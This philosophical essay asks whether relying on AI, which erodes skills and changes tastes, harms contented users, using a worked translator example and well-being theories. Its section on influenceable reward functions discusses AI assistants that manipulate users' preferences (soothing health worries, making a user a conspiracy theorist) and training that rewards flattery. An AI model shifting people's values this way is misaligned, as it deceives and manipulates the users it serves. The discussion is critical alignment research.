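L. A. Paul (2014) argues in *Transformative Experience* that some experiences can't be imagined by anyone who hasn't had them, and that they can also change what people value. Becoming a parent is her best-known example. Before making such a choice, people can't know what the outcome would be like for them, so they can't choose rationally by imagining it and asking how much they would value it.

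Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, replies that a woman can imagine parenthood, and that even if she couldn't, she could rely on what others told her about its value. Harman also considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are thinking of how glad they are that their children exist.

The same objection applies to asking people who already rely on AI. The translator could ask colleagues what five years of delegating to AI are like, but their tastes may have changed as hers would. She would do better to ask them for details than for an overall judgement. A colleague can reliably tell her that he no longer reads novels in Portuguese, even if he is a poor judge of whether that matters.

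Relying on AI is a smaller commitment than becoming a parent, since the translator can try it for a month and stop. But for that reason, she may never face a decision that feels big enough to seek advice about. And if her tastes change only after three years, she won't learn much about that change from a one-month trial.

Pettigrew reports a related worry that Paul and Cass Sunstein raised in 2019 about nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer people without forbidding anything. One test of whether a nudge is legitimate is whether the people it steered approve of it. The worry is that they may approve only because the nudge changed their values. An employer who introduces an AI and asks the staff three years later whether they are happy with it relies on the same test. If the employer had also asked them beforehand, the two answers might conflict, but the employer would at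 least see the conflict.

### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and a choice as something the group has to decide together. For each option, he asks how much each self would value the result if the person took that option. He then adds up the answers, giving each self a weight. When the outcomes are certain, the value of option $a$ is

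$$V(a) = \sum_i \alpha_i^{a}\, U_i^{a}(a)$$

where $U_i^{a}(a)$ is how much the self at time $i$ would value the outcome of $a$ if the person chose $a$, and $\alpha_i^{a}$ is that self's weight.

If we count one self for each of the translator's five years, all five would rate staying in practice at 50. If she delegates, the first three selves rate the whole course at 43.5 and the last two rate it at 55. With equal weights the average is 48.1, so she should stay in practice. Delegating has the higher weighted average only if the last two selves get more than about 56% of the weight, although they cover only 40% of the time.

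The result would be very different if both courses were judged by both her original and her changed tastes. Staying in practice would then come out better only if her original tastes had at least 86% of the weight, because it scores so low by her changed tastes. Pettigrew leaves that low score out because someone who stays in practice never acquires the changed tastes.

He finds few rules that the weights must obey, but thinks it reasonable to give more weight to selves with whom one shares more values, memories and beliefs. One of his characters, Fernando, can commit himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, though he expects to want the money for his children when he retires. Fernando may give his retired self less weight because that self's values are so far from his own.

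The earlier and later judgements can still disagree if the translator weights her past and future selves by how many tastes she shares with them. At the start, she shares few tastes with her later selves, so she gives them little weight and stays in practice. If she applies the same method in her fifth year, her early selves seem distant. If she gives them 40% of the weight and her later selves 60%, delegation comes out ahead by 50.4 to 50.

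Pettigrew argues separately for giving weight to the preferences of past selves. In his example, Roshni's grandmother gave up her own interests to educate Roshni and wanted her to go to university. Pettigrew thinks that Roshni may take this wish into account after her grandmother's death. More controversially, he thinks that people who have justly benefited from someone's sacrifices ought to give that person's preferences some weight, and that the same applies when that person is their own past self.

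The translator has clients because her earlier self spent years building a reputation. Perhaps she owes something to that earlier self, who wanted the skill to last. But Pettigrew doesn't count an action as a sacrifice if the person expected something in return. If the translator studied hard so that she would earn well later, as she now does, her work was an investment rather than a sacrifice.

Pettigrew also warns against mistaking temptation for a change of values. Bill, a lifelong atheist, is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill probably still has his old values and is struggling to act on them. Brenda, by contrast, is converted by Michelangelo's *Pietà* while she believes she has years to live. When a car accident leaves her dying soon afterwards, her wish for a priest reflects her new values. The software engineers who kept planning to rely less on AI,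 and kept failing, sound more like Bill. An observer doesn't have to choose between their earlier and later judgements, because they still hold the earlier one.

### Eight rules for an AI that can change its user

The problem becomes more pressing when an AI can influence which judgement a person ends up with. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. The assistant can respect either what she first asked for or what she wants now.

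In another version of the example, developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It has learnt that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly, feels no guilt, and is truly satisfied. She might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her first request.

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a decision process whose reward function can change. At each step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$ and the person is in a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI takes an action $a_t$. Both states may then change, with probabilities

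$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

In an ordinary decision process, one reward function scores every step. Here each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, so the same step can have different scores. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. Let $J_\theta(\pi)$ be the total reward to expect from policy $\pi$ when $R_\theta$ scores every step. The situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every reward function that the person could come to have. In other words, for any policy $\pi$ there is a cognitive state $\theta$, among those the person could reach, by whose reward function some other policy $\pi'$ does better:

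$$J_\theta(\pi') > J_\theta(\pi)$$

In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. He currently wants never to see them, but would always want to see them if he became a conspiracy theorist, so no policy is best according to both his current and his later preferences.

The translator's situation is ambiguous too. The best five-year plan by her original tastes, worth 51, is to work unaided for four years and delegate only in the last, but by her changed tastes it is best to delegate throughout.

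Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for what an AI should maximise in such cases. The table applies them to an AI that must steer the translator towards either five years of delegating or five years of working unaided.

| Rule | Tastes that count | Better course for her | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those she holds in each year | Delegating, 51.1 to 50 | Rewards making people easier to please |
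| Final | Those she ends up with on each course | Delegating, 55 to 50 | Ignores what she wanted before |
| Initial | Those she starts with | Practice, 50 to 43.5 | Can lock in early tastes, good or bad |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI | Practice, 50 to 43.5 | Gives up on the AI helping her tastes improve |
| Constrained real-time | Those she holds in each year, if the AI leaves them alone | Practice, because delegating changes her tastes | May leave the AI with almost nothing to do |
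| Myopic | Those she holds now, one step ahead | Delegating, 11 to 10 in year 1 | Misses later costs |
| Privileged | One set that somebody has judged correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set she could come to have | Practice, because her original tastes reject delegating | Often permits only doing nothing |

Under the final rule, the scores are 55 to 50, not 55 to 15, because each course is scored by the tastes she would have at its end. Carroll and colleagues found that every rule either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. The initial rule can do harm even where it seems to respect the person. In their adaptation of Parfit's story, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that follows his initial wishes pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he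 is miserable.

Some existing training methods resemble these rules, although nobody chose them for this purpose. Recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly follow the real-time rule, because people click on what they want at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to the final rule, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

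Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem. Under the real-time rule, delegation scores higher than practice if the translator retires after one or two years, lower if she retires after three (29.1 against 30), and higher again if she retires after four or more. The decline in her skill is missed over a short period, but over a long one her changed tastes have more years to make up for it. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the long-run result for simple cases with two sets of tastes and an irreversible change. If life after the change has a higher average reward than the best life without it, the real-time rule will favour the change over a long enough period. The translator's average would be 11 after the change and 10 without it.

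The rule of unambiguous desirability is the most promising for reliance on AI because it is less strict when the translator can mix the two ways of working. Under this rule, a plan must score at least as high as having no AI by every set of tastes. If she delegates only in her last year before retiring, the plan scores 51 by her original tastes and 23 by her changed tastes, compared with 50 and 15 for never delegating. Delegating in the last two years also passes, with 50.6 and 31, but delegating in the last three fails because it scores 49.1 by her original tastes. The two judgements can therefore agree on some delegation late in a career. In Bob's case no such compromise exists, so the AI can only leave him alone.

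### The same numbers with a different history

Carroll and colleagues observe that changing the story behind an example, while keeping all its mathematics, can make influence that looked sinister look welcome. The same is true of the translator. Perhaps she used to translate unaided out of vanity, and learnt over three years of editing to care more about a good text than about who wrote the first draft. Or perhaps she now finds unaided work tedious because she has lost the ability to tell a good sentence from an adequate one, which once made the work rewarding. The 11, the 3 and the five-year totals are the same in both stories. In the first, she has learnt something, which is a reason to trust her later judgement. In the second, she has lost part of her ability to judge, so her earlier judgement deserves more weight.

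Kanwal and Tran propose that AI systems should ensure the way people's values develop stays "reflectively endorsed". This condition alone doesn't help with the translator, because she might reflect carefully before the change and reject it, then reflect carefully afterwards and endorse it. They also want people's values to develop on good evidence and without manipulation. These conditions are more useful here because an observer can investigate both by looking at how the change came about.

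The observer can also ask what the translator thought of the change itself. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued it a little less and frivolity a little more. If the translator had hoped to become less precious about her work, her earlier and later selves wouldn't really be opposed, even though the delegated years score only 43.5 by her original tastes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent such a wish.

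None of this guarantees an answer. Suppose the translator can still tell a good translation from a dull one as well as ever and knows what she has given up, but now likes editing more, whereas her earlier self knew just as much and preferred translating. Carroll and colleagues suspect that there may be no single best policy when preferences change, but they point out that people still help each other acceptably without one. A good friend might have urged her to keep a few unaided jobs each year while she still cared about them, but wouldn't now insist that she go back to translating.

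## Deciding whether the loss is a harm

An observer who can't decide between the translator's earlier and later judgements can instead ask whether delegating has left her worse off. To answer that, the observer must choose another life to compare hers with and a theory of what makes a life go well. Two people who agree on every fact about the translator can still disagree about whether AI has harmed her if they choose different comparisons or theories.

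### Worse off than what?

The usual account of harm is comparative. In the version Hanna (2015) gives in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, an event is harmful overall to a person if they would have been better off in the closest possible world where it didn't occur, meaning the world most like ours apart from the missing event. The word "overall" matters because an event can do both good and harm. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, gives the example of a parent who uses moderate force to get a struggling child vaccinated. The force harms the child in one respect, but probably not all things considered. Likewise, the translator's fading skill may harm her in one respect while her reliance on AI leaves her better off overall.

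A seemingly simpler test of harm compares people with how they were before, and *What it means for an event to harm* develops a version of it. The crudest version fails, as Eggleston shows with an example from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. A doctor gives a terminally ill patient the best available treatment. The patient still suffers more than before, but less than they would have without it, so the doctor has helped someone who is now worse off. A comparison with the past also overlooks the loss to people who never acquire an ability, such as trainees who improve with an AI but would have improved more without it.

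So the comparison has to be with what would have happened otherwise, but Norcross has a counterexample to that too. Suppose the hot-tempered basketball coach Bobby Knight chokes someone, and that if he hadn't, he would have attacked her even more violently. In the closest world without the choking she is worse off, so the choking seems to have benefited her, which is absurd. Eggleston accepts this counterexample but defends the comparative account on other readings that compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing or had not been there.

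Reliance on AI raises the same difficulty. If the translator hadn't used her AI, she would probably have used a competitor's, and her skill would have faded just as fast. By the closest-world comparison, her AI has therefore done her no harm, and the same would be true of the competitor's if she had chosen it instead. To judge the practice of delegating, an observer has to compare her situation with one in which she used neither product.

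There are at least three candidates for the other life. The figures below use the translator's original tastes and the assumption that her skill would stay at 1 if she translated alone one day a week and the AI drafted the rest. A year of this is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 11 = 10.8.

| Compared with | Worth over five years | Her 43.5 from delegating is |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 50 | 6.5 lower |
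| AI with a day of practice a week | 54 | 10.5 lower |
| A colleague who delegates as she does | 43.5 | The same |

The comparison with no AI suits someone who wants to know whether the technology has been good for her. Someone who wants to know whether she used it well, or whether its makers designed it well, should compare her with the translator who practises. But that second comparison sets a demanding standard for harm. If delegating had brought her 52, she would be better off than without AI, and it would be odd to say the AI had harmed her because she could have had 54.

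Norcross has a case that supports the opposite conclusion. A stranger can press any of a hundred buttons that control how much a man will suffer. If she presses none, he will be in agony, and if she presses 0, he will feel nothing. She presses 99, which barely reduces his suffering. Norcross thinks she plainly hasn't benefited him, since she could have prevented all of it, but Eggleston disputes this. A company is in a similar but far milder position if it leaves its customers barely better off than they would be with no AI, when a version that preserved their skills would have cost no more.

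Comparing the translator with her colleagues is the worst of the three tests of harm, because a loss that everybody shares doesn't show up. But other people's reliance still matters, because it changes what her own unaided work would have been worth. Suppose most translators delegate, clients come to expect lower prices, and a year of unaided work at full skill is now worth only 8. If she alone keeps working unaided, she gets 40 over five years, whereas if she delegates she gets 43.5. Delegating therefore makes her better off, given what everyone else does. But the spread of reliance through her profession has harmed her, since she and her colleagues would each have had 50 if none of them had started.

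Norcross concludes that the right comparison depends on the conversation. For example, a father's will leaves his son half the estate. Without a will the son would have inherited everything, but he has neglected his father and deserves nothing. It is true to say that the will harmed him when people are discussing how he planned to invest the whole estate, and true to say that it benefited him when they are discussing his neglect. Eggleston objects that, on this view, someone could correctly say, "Yesterday I called that act a harm, and what I said was true, but the act was not a harm."

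Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), make the choice of comparison explicit. They add a default level of well-being, $d$, to a causal model. Leaving out the technical conditions on causation, an event harms someone if it leads to an outcome $o$ and some alternative event would have led to an outcome $o'$ such that

$$u(o) < d \quad \text{and} \quad u(o) < u(o')$$

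where $u$ measures how good each outcome is for the person. With the default at 50, five years of delegating harm the translator. With the default at 43.5, they don't. If the default is 54, working entirely without AI harms her as well, because it brings her only 50 and a better alternative was open to her. Beckers and colleagues expect people to disagree about defaults and regard the room for disagreement as a feature of their definition.

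Other philosophers narrow the choice of alternative to compare with. Thieme argues in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit* that a situation raises a question about what is good for a person, and that only some of their possible acts are relevant to it. A translator deciding how to work next year can't bring about a world without AI, but she can practise once a week. Northcott, in *Harm and Causation*, builds the contrast into the claim, so that delegating *rather than practising* harms her, or delegating *rather than refusing AI* does. Carlson (2018) tentatively argues that making harm claims contrastive does little to answer his objections to the comparative account. Stating the contrast is still good practice, because "AI has harmed her" can be true compared with one alternative and false compared with another.

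The PhD student Adam Wingårdh has a more basic objection, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). He argues that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off otherwise. This might apply to the letter writer. If she had kept writing, she might have written her brother a clumsy letter that ended the friendship, or one that he kept for life. An observer can still estimate how people like her tend to fare with and without AI, which is often enough for an employer or a school but less help to someone who wants to know whether she is worse off.

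Seana Shiffrin defines harm without comparisons. As Rabenberg summarizes her view in *Harm*, a harm is a condition so alien to a person that it clashes with their will or is severely separated from it. That fits the Claude users who looked at a message they had sent and said it wasn't them. The letter writer's will has probably changed with her circumstances, so the two may no longer clash. On this account, her contentment is strong evidence that she hasn't been harmed, but that inference is the one in dispute.

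### What makes a life go well

Supporters of the comparative account often count its compatibility with any theory of well-being as an advantage. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm: The Counterfactual Comparative Account*, calls this neutrality illusory, because people's judgements of harm already draw on implicit views about well-being. In any case, anyone using the account must decide what "better off" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard division into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories. Here, desire theories need to be divided further and L. W. Sumner's theory treated separately, because both try to deal with people who are content for bad reasons.

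#### Hedonism

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that pleasant experiences outweigh unpleasant ones. A hedonist can count the contented letter writer as harmed even though she feels no pain at her loss, because she may have given up a pleasure she no longer thinks about, such as the satisfaction of finally getting a hard sentence right. If her free evenings give her less pleasure than that did, she is worse off, even if she doesn't mind.

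Hedonism has more trouble with losses that never affect her experience. Suppose her brother finds the letters cold but never tells her and treats her as warmly as before. Hedonism implies that she is no worse off. Robert Nozick's experience machine generalizes this objection. Many people would refuse to spend their lives in a machine that gave them any experiences they liked, apparently because they want real friends and achievements. Hedonists reply that people may simply be attached to the life they know. Someone who discovered that their whole life so far had taken place in such a machine might well choose to stay in it. Hedonists can add that people often want things that do them no good, so refusing to enter the machine doesn't prove that it would be bad for them.

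#### Satisfaction of actual desires

On the simplest desire theory, people do well to the extent that they get what they actually want. The letter writer no longer wants to write her own letters, so her inability to write them frustrates no desire. But she still wants her brother to feel understood. If the AI's letters make him feel handled rather than understood, that desire goes unmet even if she never finds out, and she is worse off.

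The obvious objection is that the theory makes giving up too easy. In *From the Perspective of Prudence*, Heathwood (2024) considers whether someone looking after their own interests has as much reason to change their desires to fit the world as to change the world to fit their desires. If so, a person who loses an ability could fully remedy the loss by no longer wanting the ability.

A defender can reply that satisfied desires add up. When the letter writer wanted to write well and could, she had one more satisfied desire than she has now, so dropping it was a loss unless something replaced it. This reply faces an objection from Parfit's example of a man addicted to a drug that gives him no pleasure and never runs out. Every morning he wants the drug badly and gets it, but nobody would envy him. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) may answer the objection by distinguishing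 being disposed to pursue something from finding it genuinely attractive. If only genuine attraction counts, the addict gains nothing from the drug. Someone who opens a chatbot thirty times a day out of habit may not gain much either, although a researcher who infers desires from choices would record thirty satisfied desires.

#### Satisfaction of informed desires

Other theorists count only the desires people would have if they were better informed. Richard Arneson's version, which Voorhoeve describes as influential, equates a person's welfare with the satisfaction of her ideally rational preferences about her own life. On this view, whether the letter writer is harmed depends on whether she would still prefer to delegate if she could see everything the AI's letters lack. Her actual contentment does little to settle that question.

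She may need the ability she has lost to see that, and if she regained it, she would have different tastes and perhaps different needs. A wine expert's informed preference for an old Burgundy doesn't make the bottle good for a guest who can't tell it from the house red. The best reply is to ask what the informed woman would want *for* the woman she actually is. She might advise her to write two letters a year by hand, to the people who would notice, rather than to take up letter-writing again. This makes the theory more sensible but harder to apply, because nobody can ask the informed woman what she would advise.

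#### Sumner's authentic happiness

Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) identifies well-being with authentic happiness, which includes satisfaction with one's life as a whole. Happiness is authentic if the person's values are their own and they aren't missing information that would change how they feel about their life. So if the letter writer would be dismayed to learn how far her writing has declined, her present contentment doesn't establish that she is doing well. If she wouldn't mind, then not knowing about the decline doesn't make her happiness inauthentic.

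Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's conditions for authenticity lead him to extreme subjectivism. That might be worrying in the letter writer's case, because her own priorities determine which facts would move her. If those priorities have narrowed along with her skill, she will pass Sumner's test because she has stopped caring about what she would learn. Making the conditions stricter creates a different difficulty. Hawkins points out in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* that theories like Sumner's must sort flawed attitudes from sound ones, and that this is hard to do while giving the person's own point of view final authority.

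Sumner's defenders can say that respecting someone's authority doesn't require accepting every answer they give. A patient who agrees to an operation after hearing a false account of its risks hasn't really agreed, and a doctor can recognise this without disputing the patient's values. This reply works well for false beliefs about the letters, but less well for a loss of taste, where there is no particular false belief to correct.

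#### Objective lists and capabilities

On an objective-list theory, several things are good for people whether or not they want them. *Can I get a little less life satisfaction please* (2023) mentions knowledge, love and friendship, and says pleasure and satisfied preferences may also be on the list. If writing hard letters was part of how the letter writer understood other people, losing the ability is bad for her even though she is content. If it was just a knack, like tying fishing flies, losing it probably isn't bad for her.

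A well-known example from Thomas Nagel makes it easier to believe that something can be good for a person who is wholly indifferent to it, which critics find hard to accept. An intelligent adult suffers a brain injury that leaves him as contented as a well-fed infant, with an infant's wishes, all of which his carers satisfy. Most people think something terrible has happened to him. So some losses of ability harm people who can't mind them. The example doesn't show that losing the ability to write letters is such a loss, and anyone who thinks it is still has to defend putting that ability on the list.

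In the capability approach, what matters is what people are able to do or be, and Nussbaum's version leaves them free not to use an ability. Reliance on AI complicates this because a person who chooses not to use a skill that needs practice loses it. The assessment also depends on how an observer describes the capability. The letter writer can still send a good letter of condolence, and faster than before, but she can no longer find the words herself. An observer would record a gain if the capability is listed as "being able to communicate" and a loss if it is listed as "being able to say what one means unaided".

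#### The translator under each theory

The table compares five years of delegating with five years of staying in practice, for the version of the translator whose tastes changed after three years.

| Theory | Is she worse off for delegating? | What an observer would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No, by 51.1 to 50, if the figures measure enjoyment | Whether she enjoys editing as much as she thinks |
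| Actual desires | No, by 51.1 to 50, if the figures measure how far she gets what she wants | Whether she has other desires that the AI's drafts frustrate |
| Informed desires | Yes, by 43.5 to 50, if knowing more would bring back her original tastes | What she would want if she could see what the drafts lack |
| Authentic happiness | No, if she would stay satisfied after learning the size of her loss | Whether she is informed and her values are her own |
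| Objective list | Yes, if translating gave her understanding or achievement that nothing has replaced | What she has done with the time |
| Capabilities | Yes, if translating unaided is itself a capability that matters | Whether translating well with an AI is enough |

On any of these theories, an observer cannot tell from her contentment alone whether the loss is a harm. Even on the theories most favourable to her, contentment is only part of what matters, because she could be content and still have less pleasure, or fewer satisfied desires, than she would otherwise have had.

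### Dorsey: a red herring

Neither the table nor the theories behind it mention whether the translator's preference for editing is adaptive, and Dale Dorsey's argument supports leaving this out. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) takes no stand on whether the standard examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, but argues that if they are, it can't be *because* they are adaptive. Philosophers have often treated such preferences as a reason to adjust their theories of welfare, morality or justice, which Dorsey considers a mistake.

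Two editors, for example, spend their days correcting AI drafts. Both prefer this to translating, and neither could translate a novel alone. The first used to translate and stopped wanting to as her skill faded, while the second never learnt and was never interested. If editing satisfies both equally, a desire theorist has no reason to think that it does the second more good than the first. If translating is a great human achievement, both lack it. Any fault in the first editor's life is also in the second's, even though the second's preference didn't adapt to anything.

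In some theories, including Sumner's and Colburn's, a preference's history matters, but adaptation to limited options isn't what makes a preference faulty. Colburn objects to the filmgoers' craving for ice cream as much as to the fox's scorn for grapes, even though the filmgoers had plenty of options.

A preference's history can still be evidence of whether it depends on a mistake. The history of the ability also matters to comparative harm. The first editor may have lost something through AI, but the second lost nothing, because they would never have learnt to translate anyway. So an observer who wants to know whether the letter writer has been harmed has to find out what she lost through the AI and whether having it was good for her, but doesn't have to prove that her preference is adaptive.

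### Skills and human capacities

To identify what is worth keeping, Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, separates particular skills, such as basket-weaving, hunting or coding, from a small set of core human capacities: to know and reason, to form caring and moral relationships, to create, and to exert one's will. She also includes physical capacities but doesn't discuss them. People have always let skills lapse when a tool freed them for something else, and she accepts that this can be harmless. In her view, weakening a core capacity is always a cause for concern, because exercising these capacities well is part of human flourishing.

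Perfectionism, which is related to objective list theories, holds that the good life consists in developing what is central to human nature. It values the exercise of human abilities as well as the results. A climber who reaches the summit of Everest has achieved something that a passenger dropped there by helicopter hasn't, although they enjoy the same view. Similarly, someone who sends a perfect apology written by an AI has the result without having exercised the ability to write it.

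Ferdman also explains why people might not miss what they lose. Someone who learns a skill properly also learns to value it, mostly from teachers and companions who already do. A person who has developed a capacity only shallowly can't appreciate its higher levels, and so is little inclined to reach them. Once enough people are like this, nobody is left to teach others to value the capacity, and it may waste away across a whole society. Ferdman therefore thinks it is unrealistic to expect individuals to resist this by willpower. She asks whether an environment invites people to use their capacities or discourages them from doing so, and calls the discouraging kind "capacity-hostile".

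Ferdman's main example is an AI assistant that plans its user's life. Forming a plan means deciding between options, fitting them together, coordinating with other people and taking responsibility if the plan fails. Someone who follows an assistant's schedule does much less of this, even if the schedule is excellent and matches their values. Ferdman accepts the use of a sophisticated calendar, or handing over planning in a way that lets someone exercise their capacities elsewhere. She worries about an assistant that is always available and takes over planning, advice and company at once.

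Ferdman's argument depends on distinguishing skills from capacities, and most cases are hard to classify. Writing a letter of condolence is a skill, but it also draws on the capacity to care for others. The letter writer might exercise that capacity just as fully by sitting with the widow for an afternoon. If so, her core capacities are intact and the loss may be harmless. If she thought hard about other people's troubles only when writing the letters, Ferdman's concern applies directly. An assistant can also expand a capacity it appears to replace. A man who has never been able to keep a plan in his head may hold a job and see his friends for the first time because an AI organises his week.

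The evidence for a general decline in capacities is also too weak to support the theory. Ferdman cites the Polish colonoscopy study, but it concerns a specialised skill, and the later Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. She calls some of her other evidence tentative, including a report that young people who grew up with smartphones struggle with empathy and managing their time. Her work gives an observer a reason to care more about some losses than others, but it does not show how often those losses occur.

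### Autonomy within a field

A person can govern their own life well in general and still lose control of one part of it. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) call the ability to govern oneself within a field "domain-specific autonomy" and divide it into two components. One is skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgements in the field. The other is forming values and preferences about the field that are genuinely one's own.

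Like Ferdman, they don't object to every loss. A programmer who becomes worse at coding alone may have no complaint if she now writes better code with the AI than she ever did without it. They worry more about people who still have to make decisions or check them. A radiologist learns to recognise when a patient's breathing has spoilt a scan, but AI systems usually give no comparable warning when they go wrong. Users then have to rely on general claims about accuracy, and may accept bad answers or reject good ones. If their own skill and their confidence in it are also fading, they become less able to notice when their decisions no longer serve their purposes.

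Buijsman and colleagues consider changes in values more serious, because people find them harder to detect and reverse. They suggest that a change is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, since otherwise they can't judge whether it fits who they are. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people used a biased language model to help them write about whether social media is good for society. Those who had this help tended to argue for the side the model was biased towards, and to give similar opinions when asked afterwards. Only 10% detected the bias when it matched their existing view, and only 30% when it contradicted their view. In another experiment, by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making the same errors after the researchers removed it.

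Something similar could happen to the translator. If every draft she corrects is smooth and slightly flat, she may come to equate good translation with smoothness. But these experiments don't establish this, because they measured effects shortly after people used an AI, whereas a translator's standards would shift over years. Buijsman and colleagues only postulate such long-term change. Jakesch's participants could also have noticed the bias if someone had pointed it out.

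Whether a loss of autonomy counts as a harm depends on which of the theories above one accepts. The loss bears directly on well-being for Sumner and for anyone who puts autonomy on an objective list. For a hedonist, it matters only if it makes life less pleasant, and it may not if the translator enjoys her smooth drafts.

### Losses, risks and wrongs

So far the question has been whether relying on AI makes the user worse off. People also use "harm" to mean that someone else is in danger or that someone has behaved badly, and the user's lack of regret has almost no bearing on either.

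An endoscopist whose unaided detection rate has fallen earns the same pay and has more pleasant work, and on most theories of well-being she may have lost nothing important. But her patients can lose a great deal. If the fall in the Polish records was real and due to AI, the doctors found adenomas in six fewer patients per hundred unaided colonoscopies, and whether the doctors mind makes no difference to those six patients. The accounting firm's clients were in a similar but less dangerous position.

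An overall gain can hide this sort of risk. Suppose the AI raises detection by 4 percentage points when it is on (an invented figure), and the doctors' unaided rate falls by 6. A hospital that uses the AI in 800 of every 1,000 colonoscopies finds adenomas in 32 more patients with it and 12 fewer without it, a net gain of 20. The two effects cancel out if the hospital uses the AI in 60% of colonoscopies, and at 50% it finds adenomas in 10 fewer patients overall.

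Even at 80%, the average doesn't resolve the 12 patients' complaint. Beckers and colleagues describe a similar dispute over a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do but misses one patient's operable tumour. He dies, and a human would probably have caught the tumour. His family and the hospital agree about the facts but disagree about the default, the outcome with which his death should be compared. The family compares it with what would have happened under a human diagnosis. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy.

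A wrong also differs from a harm, because somebody can wrong a person without leaving them worse off. Suppose a company finds that customers stay longer if they can't write without its assistant, so it removes a feature that taught people to improve their own drafts and announces that it has simplified the screen. The letter writer had never used that feature and never would have, so removing it doesn't change her skill, her letters or her evenings. But the company has still wronged her by lying to her in order to make her dependent. She feels no regret because she doesn't know about the lie, so her lack of regret doesn't show that the company treated her acceptably.

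Buijsman and colleagues report that some philosophers locate the fault in manipulation in what the manipulator intends, and others in the manipulator's carelessness. Neither fault requires that the victim end up worse off. People can therefore condemn the lie without first settling what well-being is, though someone who counts autonomy as part of well-being might insist that the letter writer is worse off simply because a company has tried to manage her.

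A loss can also occur without anyone doing wrong. The makers of the translator's AI might have warned her plainly that her skill would fade, offered her exercises, and reminded her every month to translate something by herself. If she ignored all this and ended the five years 6.5 points worse off, she would have lost something but would have no complaint against them.

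## Knowing when to believe people who are content

Contented people are often right, but someone who has learnt how contentment can mislead may stop noticing when they are. Suppose the letter writer tells a friend that her life is better with the AI, and he replies that she only thinks so because her preferences have adapted. He hasn't pointed to anything wrong with her letters or her evenings. She can't really answer him either, because he will take anything she says in favour of her life as more adaptation.

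### Disabled people who say they are happy

Many disabled people say that they value being disabled, and listeners often conclude that they have simply adapted to a bad situation. In *Disability and adaptive preference*, Elizabeth Barnes (2009) objects that this explanation could discredit almost anyone. Someone could point out that a gay man can't have a biological child with his partner, and say that he only likes being gay because he has adapted to it. Everyone's body rules something out. Men can't give birth, but nobody treats a man's contentment with that as a sign that he has adapted to a bad situation. Barnes argues that to call a preference adaptive in Sen's or Nussbaum's sense, a listener must already have reason to think the person's condition is bad, so calling it adaptive can't show that the condition is bad.

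In *Precis of The Minority Body*, Barnes summarises her view that a physical disability doesn't by itself make a life better or worse, though it may do either for a particular person. She also thinks listeners who dismiss what disabled people say about their lives often commit "testimonial injustice", Miranda Fricker's term for giving someone's word too little credit out of prejudice. According to Marsh (2019) in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, Barnes points out that most people in the 1950s thought it common sense that being gay was less good than being straight.

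Her point about circular reasoning applies to AI. An observer who thinks everyone should write their own letters will see the letter writer's calm as adaptation, while one who thinks of letters as a chore will see it as good sense. Neither has learnt anything from the letter writer, and to do so they need evidence about the loss that doesn't depend on their own opinion of letter writing, such as how readers rate her unaided letters.

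The charge of prejudice applies less often, because most people who rely on AI don't belong to a group that others have long tended to disbelieve. But when a dyslexic man says he is satisfied with having an AI write his letters, people may doubt him out of much the same prejudice.

As Carter notes in *Minority Minds*, Barnes also limits her argument to physical disability. Losing the ability to walk doesn't make a man a worse judge of his life. But if the letter writer can no longer tell a good letter from one that merely reads smoothly, she has become a worse judge of letters, which are the subject in question. That is a reason to check what she says about the letters, but not to doubt what she says about everything else.

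### Being happy and being no worse off

Even someone who trusts people completely has to notice what they are claiming. Marsh separates "I'm happy being disabled" from "my disability doesn't make me worse off", and both from the claim that disabled people in general are no worse off. He thinks it would be unjust not to believe people who say they are happy, because they are well placed to know what they value. But a claim about whether they would have been better off otherwise goes beyond their experience. Marsh feels sure he would have been less happy as a lawyer in Australia than he is as a philosopher in Minnesota, but admits he probably doesn't know it.

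A woman who has always been deaf has the same difficulty in saying whether she would have preferred to hear. Marsh thinks we should give much more weight to the word of a deaf woman who used to hear. By this standard, the letter writer is a better witness than a student who has always had an AI, because she has lived with and without one. The student can tell us that he likes his life, but not whether he would have enjoyed writing.

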